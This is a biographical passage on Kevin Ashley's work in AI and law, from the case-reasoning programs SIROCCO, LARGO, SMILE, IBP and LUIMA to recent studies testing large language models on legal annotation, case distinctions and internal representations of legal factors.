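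McLaren tested SIROCCO by comparing its suggestions with the provisions and cases the board had cited. SIROCCO did better than a full-text search program and better than a version of itself without the connections between provisions and facts. The second comparison is more informative because it isolates the effect of those connections, the main idea behind the program. The board's citations are an imperfect standard, though, since a provision the board left out could still be relevant.

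Truth-Teller set out reasons on both sides, and SIROCCO found material for an engineer or a student to think about, but McLaren and Ashley left the moral decision to people. This was sensible on technical grounds alone, because neither program could weigh conflicting obligations in a case it hadn't seen before. In October 2001 Ashley and a colleague presented the work on abstract rules and specific facts to the Board of Ethical Review.

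Rosa Pinkus, who taught ethics to bioengineering students at Pittsburgh, brought the research into the classroom. With Ashley and Ilya Goldin, an ISP student, she worked on PETE, a program to help students write analyses of ethics cases. The three also studied how to grade such analyses reliably, which was difficult because a teacher can't mark an ethics essay by checking whether the student reached the correct answer. An NSF grant of $420,000 supported work on collaborative, case-based learning in engineering ethics from 2002 to 2005.

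### LARGO and the Supreme Court

In the mid-2000s Ashley returned to the hypotheticals that HYPO had started from. CATO had taught students to argue from decided cases but not to handle cases invented by a judge. With a $650,000 NSF grant that ran from 2004 to 2009, he worked on the program LARGO (Legal Argument Graph Observer) with Aleven, computer scientist Niels Pinkwart and ISP doctoral student Collin Lynch.

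In *Teaching a process model of legal argument with hypotheticals*, Ashley (2009) sets out the idea of using Supreme Court oral arguments as examples for first-year students. In these arguments, an advocate proposes a test, or rule for deciding the case. When a Justice challenges the test with a hypothetical, the advocate can change the test, distinguish the hypothetical, or accept the result.

Students use LARGO to turn a transcript into a diagram of these moves. In the *Sony* argument, one box would hold the studios' proposed rule and another the question about Xerox machines. The student links the boxes to one another and to the passages they came from. LARGO can check the structure of the diagram. If a hypothetical isn't linked to any test, for example, a hint can suggest that the student think about what the Justice was challenging. The program can't interpret the text in the boxes,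 so students rate one another's wording of the tests.

The first classroom experiment, in 2006, used fewer than forty paid volunteers from the first-year class. Some used LARGO, and others read the same transcripts and took notes in an ordinary text window. The two groups' overall results didn't differ significantly, but among students with lower law school admission test scores, those who had used LARGO did better on some kinds of question. This was encouraging because those students might need the most help, but a benefit found only in part of a small sample could easily be due to chance.

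When Ashley's group repeated the experiment in 2007 as a required part of a first-year course, the advantage disappeared. One possible reason is that the students put in less effort than the volunteers had and seldom asked for LARGO's advice. That could explain the result, but it wouldn't show that the diagrams work, and most students in an ordinary course are not volunteers.

Ashley was open about the setback. In July 2008 he gave a talk, "Twists and Turns in Teaching Argumentation with Computers," at a workshop on what goes wrong in AI research. That December he gave another in Florence, "Teaching Argumentation with Computers: One step back, two steps forward?" Lynch went on to write his dissertation on whether the diagrams could at least help a teacher see which students were struggling.

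### Standing in the field

Ashley's reputation grew with these projects. *Reasoning with Reasons in Case-Based Comparisons*, his paper with McLaren, won a distinguished paper award at the first International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning in 1995. In January 2000 he received Pittsburgh's Chancellor's Distinguished Research Award, in the junior scholar category according to the University of Pittsburgh School of Law's *Kevin D. Ashley*. He was praised in the award letter for both the model of legal reasoning and the work on ethics.

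The American Association for Artificial Intelligence elected Ashley a fellow in 2002 for contributions to "computationally modeling case-based and analogical reasoning in law and practical ethics." In April 2009 the university gave him a $25,000 teaching innovation award for a project in which students review one another's work. Like the ethics grading and LARGO, the project grew out of the question of how a computer can help teach a subject in which good answers differ.

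Ashley also chaired the program committee of the 1993 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, in Amsterdam. He was vice president of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law from 1997 to 1999 and its president in 2000 and 2001. He joined the editorial board of *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 1992 and became a co-editor-in-chief in 1999. He still has that title in his University of Pittsburgh School of Law profile, which lists his publications up to 2024.

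CATO and SIROCCO both depended on people to read each case and enter its facts. Another of Ashley's doctoral students, Stefanie Brüninghaus, had been working since the mid-1990s on a program to find the factors in the text of a case.

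## Legal texts and language models, 1997 to 2026

People could enter a couple of hundred trade secret disputes by hand, but courts publish far more opinions than anyone could encode that way. From 1997 to 2003 the National Science Foundation gave Ashley about $363,000 to develop programs that classify texts with the help of legal knowledge. Stefanie Brüninghaus worked on two of them, SMILE and IBP. SMILE looked for factors in a written account of a case, and IBP used those factors to predict who would win.

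### SMILE and IBP

SMILE learned from case summaries in which people had marked the sentences that showed each factor. A program that learns only from the words in such sentences can easily make mistakes, because company names are irrelevant to other cases and "disclosed" can help either side, depending on who disclosed what to whom. Brüninghaus and Ashley therefore tried replacing names with roles such as "plaintiff" and "defendant", and extracting simple patterns of who did what.

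Issue-Based Prediction (IBP) breaks a trade secret claim into issues. The plaintiff has to show that the information was valuable and kept secret, and that the defendant obtained or used it wrongfully. IBP sorts the factors in a new dispute by issue. If all the factors on an issue favor one side, it predicts that side will win the issue.

If the plaintiff instead took security measures but also told outsiders about its product, IBP looks for past cases with the same conflict. If plaintiffs won most of them, it hypothesizes that the plaintiff should win this issue too, then tries to explain away the exceptions. For example, a losing plaintiff might have revealed its secret in a public forum, which didn't happen in the new dispute. If IBP can't explain the exceptions, it abstains. If it finds no matching cases, it drops a factor and searches again.

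In 2003 Brüninghaus and Ashley reported that IBP had correctly predicted just over 91 percent of the outcomes in more than 180 trade secret cases, outperforming the general machine-learning methods they compared it with. It could also explain each prediction issue by issue. But people had supplied the factors, which they took from accounts of cases that courts had already decided, whereas a lawyer predicting the result of a live dispute doesn't yet know which facts the judge will accept.

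In a 2009 article, Ashley and Brüninghaus described a program that combined SMILE and IBP, so that a person no longer had to supply the factors. The program had some success, and it was the first they knew of that could reason automatically about the texts of legal cases. But SMILE was much less reliable than IBP, and its mistakes carried over into the predictions, so the main obstacle after 2009 was getting programs to read the cases.

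### Searching for arguments

In 2015 Ashley, Matthias Grabmair and five others introduced LUIMA, a program for searching court decisions that takes account of what each sentence does in the court's argument. A lawyer might want to know, for example, whether a court has ever found that a certain vaccine caused a certain injury. A search for the two terms alone will include decisions that mention both only because a witness did, or because the court was describing another case.

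LUIMA worked on decisions about compensation for vaccine injuries. It labeled sentences by type, such as those that stated a legal rule or reported a finding based on the evidence, and users could search for a match within a particular type. In a small test, it ranked relevant decisions higher than a commercial legal search service did. Ashley called this kind of search argument retrieval, to distinguish it from ordinary information retrieval. LUIMA needed much less information from the text than HYPO did, because a search program only has to find a useful passage for a lawyer to read.

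Ashley set out the larger plan in a 2017 book, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Analytics*. By then companies were selling programs that predicted the results of lawsuits from data about judges, courts and parties. Such a prediction may be accurate and help a client decide whether to settle, but it doesn't give a lawyer a legal reason to put to a judge. The older models of argument could produce such reasons but couldn't process legal texts. Ashley proposed joining the two approaches through legal text analytics, which uses language processing and machine learning to extract useful legal information from court decisions and statutes.

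He did not expect the programs of that time to read as lawyers do. In the book, he described dividing the work so that the program finds and organizes material and a person judges its value. At a roundtable in Los Angeles in February 2020, he gave a paper on when, if ever, legal apps would be able to read like lawyers.

### Language models as annotators

With text analytics, people no longer had to encode every case, but they still had to label enough sentences by hand to train a classifier, and then do it again for the next field of law. Large language models offered a way to avoid this labeling because they can follow written instructions without labeled examples.

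Ashley's main collaborator in testing language models was Jaromir Savelka. Savelka wrote his doctoral dissertation under Ashley on finding sentences in court opinions that help explain unclear terms in statutes. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of large language models* (2023), Savelka and Ashley had OpenAI's GPT models label passages from court opinions, contracts and statutes, using short definitions of each category. GPT-4 clearly outperformed the GPT-3.5 models on two of the three tasks.

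In another 2023 study, with Morgan Gray, Hannes Westermann and Huihui Xu, they gave GPT-4 the guidelines written for law students labeling how useful passages from court opinions were for interpreting a legal term. GPT-4 did about as well as the trained students. But small changes in how the instructions were formatted could change its answers considerably, a serious fault in a tool meant to label thousands of passages consistently.

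Gray, Savelka, Ashley and the law professor Wesley Oliver applied the approach to factors in a new field, traffic stops in which police suspect a car is carrying drugs. Courts decide whether the officer had reasonable grounds for suspicion, and they consider facts such as a nervous driver or an implausible travel plan. If a program can find these factors in many opinions, researchers can study which ones sway judges. In a 2024 article, the same four extended this work from identifying factors to evaluating them.

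Ashley also worked with Xu and the Pittsburgh computer scientist Diane Litman on summarizing court opinions. From 2021 to 2024, the project had a grant for using AI to improve access to justice, with $375,000 from the National Science Foundation and $225,000 from Amazon. An ordinary summarizing program may keep the colorful facts of a case but leave out the reason for the decision. Xu, Savelka and Ashley trained programs to find the sentences that state an issue, the court's conclusion and its reasons, so that a summary would include all three. Later papers dealt with how to evaluate the summaries. In one, Xu and Ashley checked whether a summary contained the answers to questions about the case.

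### Testing how models distinguish cases

Labeling a passage is only the start of an argument from precedent. CATO could also argue that a difference between two cases mattered or that it didn't. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do the same. Li Zhang, a researcher at Pittsburgh, was the lead author, and Ashley and Gray were coauthors. They first released the paper in October 2025 and presented it in Berkeley the following March.

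The models received two invented trade secret cases, each a list of four factors, and first had to list all the distinctions between them. A distinction is a difference that weakens the comparison. Either the side that won the earlier case had an advantage that is missing from the current case, or the side that lost lacked an advantage that is present in the current case.

They then had to use CATO's factor hierarchy to determine whether a lawyer could downplay or emphasize a single distinction. A lawyer can downplay a distinction if a substitute factor supports the same legal concern, and can emphasize it if no such factor exists. Because a factor may be linked to several concerns, both moves are sometimes available. A distinction counts as significant if a lawyer could emphasize it and the opponent couldn't downplay it. The hardest task was to find every significant distinction between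 the two cases. A conventional program applied the same rules to produce the answer key.

Zhang and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the "thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They also tested a version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly. Each task had 253 problems. Every model listed the distinctions perfectly. When the reasoning models judged a single distinction, their accuracy ranged from 65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92 percent for GPT-5. When they had to find all the significant distinctions, their scores ranged from 11 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 34 percent for Qwen3.

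In one of its mistakes, gpt-oss-120b classified a distinction between a new case and a precedent as significant. The two companies' products were identical in the new case, which helps the plaintiff, but not in the precedent. The model's answer said that nothing else in the precedent supported the same legal issue. But the precedent's defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supports that issue by another route through the hierarchy. The distinction could therefore be downplayed, so it wasn't significant.

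The scoring makes the collapse look somewhat worse than it was, because a model got no credit for an answer with one distinction too many or too few. Qwen3 judged distinctions correctly 79 percent of the time when it took them singly. At that rate, it would get four out of four right about 38 percent of the time, which is close to its actual score. The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 72 percent, more than twice the best score any model achieved, so GPT-5 seems to have had real trouble doing the whole analysis at once. The comparison is rough because the problems differed between tasks.

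The paper's title refers to the finding that models reasoned at greater length when they got the answer wrong. When judging single distinctions, GPT-5 generated an average of 4,456 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fall into unproductive loops. But hard problems would produce the same pattern, since they take longer and cause more mistakes. Reasoning helped overall. Without it, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 79 percent to 30 percent on single distinctions, and from 34 percent to zero on the full task.

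In a second paper from October 2025, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley tested whether models could identify when the US Supreme Court had overruled one of its own precedents. Citing an overruled case as good law is an elementary and embarrassing mistake for a lawyer. On 236 pairs of cases, the models did worse with older decisions than with modern ones. Their answers to open-ended questions sometimes had an earlier case overruling a later one.

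The 2025 scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and models have become much better at long problems with checkable answers, such as the factor exercise. The exercise also listed the factors for the models, so they did not have to identify them, a task at which SMILE had failed.

### Looking for factors inside the models

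A model that names the right factor may be responding to the legal situation or only to familiar wording. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026), Zhang and Ashley looked inside the models for evidence of which. The study covers all 26 of CATO's factors and three small models whose internals are open to inspection: Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Real opinions mix many factors, so Zhang and Ashley used invented passages of two to four sentences, each written to express one factor. In one, a genetics company keeps its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls, an example of the factor for taking no security measures. One language model wrote the passages, a second labeled them independently, and a third settled disagreements. The collection had 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. A person who checked 220 of them without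 seeing the labels agreed with the models on 217.

Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained a linear probe for each factor. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to predict whether the factor is present. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe works on new passages, the activations contain information about the factor in a form that this simple calculation can extract.

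They scored the probes by AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At the best of the three layers tested in each model, the AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor.

Zhang and Ashley then asked whether a few identifiable parts of the model held this information. A single activation usually mixes several kinds of information, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Other researchers had already released these autoencoders, which had between 16,384 and 65,536 features per layer.

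For each factor, Zhang and Ashley picked the features that best separated the training passages and tested them on new passages. At the middle layer, the best single feature had an average AUC of 0.944 to 0.954, depending on the model. The best five reached 0.986 to 0.988, while five features chosen at random scored 0.534 to 0.578. The hardest factor to capture with one feature was the defendant's use of materials under confidentiality restrictions, with an AUC of 0.861 in the smallest model. Using five features raised this to 0.970.

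Some factors shared a feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature best predicted whether a competitor could learn the secret by reverse-engineering the product and whether the defendant had done so. Trade secret lawyers must distinguish the two, because a defendant who could have reverse-engineered a product may have stolen the design instead. The shared feature seems to respond to reverse engineering in general. Other features may separate the two factors, since the full probes scored almost perfectly on both.

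The main weakness is that a much simpler classifier did nearly as well as the full probes. Zhang and Ashley trained it using only the words and pairs of neighboring words in each passage, and its AUC was also close to perfect. The probes may therefore be detecting vocabulary that goes with a factor rather than the legal situation itself. SMILE had performed poorly on summaries of real cases, so the simple classifier's high score suggests that the invented passages were unusually easy.

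Zhang and Ashley call the study a proof of concept and propose a better test, in which the wording stays nearly the same but the legal facts change. For example, someone other than the plaintiff might take the security measures. They also suggest strengthening or suppressing a feature to see whether the model's answers change. That experiment could show whether the models use information about the factors when they reason about a case. The current study shows only that the information is present in the models.

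### Teaching, liability and later honors

Ashley's teaching changed along with the research. Each spring from 2019 to 2023 he taught Applied Legal Analytics and AI, a course he had developed with colleagues. Law students took it with computer science undergraduates and engineering graduate students, and at the end small mixed teams applied machine learning to a legal problem. An older seminar had taught law students about AI through readings on models of legal reasoning. In the newer course they had to help build something, a better way to learn how much depends on the choice and labeling of the data.

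Ashley has also long dealt with who is liable when a program causes harm. In May 1987, while a doctoral student, he gave a talk at Boston University on allocating the risks of relying on expert systems. His course on computers and law covered liability for such systems in contract and tort, and a seminar at Pittsburgh examined how negligence and product liability law apply to software producers.

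In April 2018 Ashley gave an overview of the legal liability of autonomous systems at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science center in Germany. The center's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a week in which computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers discussed how to define responsibility for what such systems do. The largest working group argued at particular length about what happens when one party delegates responsibility to another.

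Ashley spent the fall of 2011 in Italy, as a visiting fellow at the European University Institute in Florence and a senior visiting fellow at the University of Bologna's Institute for Advanced Studies. He was a visiting professor in Bologna's law faculty from December 2012 to 2019 and returned to lecture there in 2022 and 2023. In May 2015 the University of Massachusetts Amherst gave him an alumni award for outstanding achievement in education, citing his work on modeling legal and ethical argument and on teaching systems for fields where people reason from cases. He received the 2022 CodeX Prize for "significant and enduring contributions to Computational Law."

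Ashley was still working at Pittsburgh in late 2026. The University of Pittsburgh School of Law lists him as a professor of law, a senior scientist at the LRDC, an adjunct professor of computer science and a faculty member in the Intelligent Systems Program.
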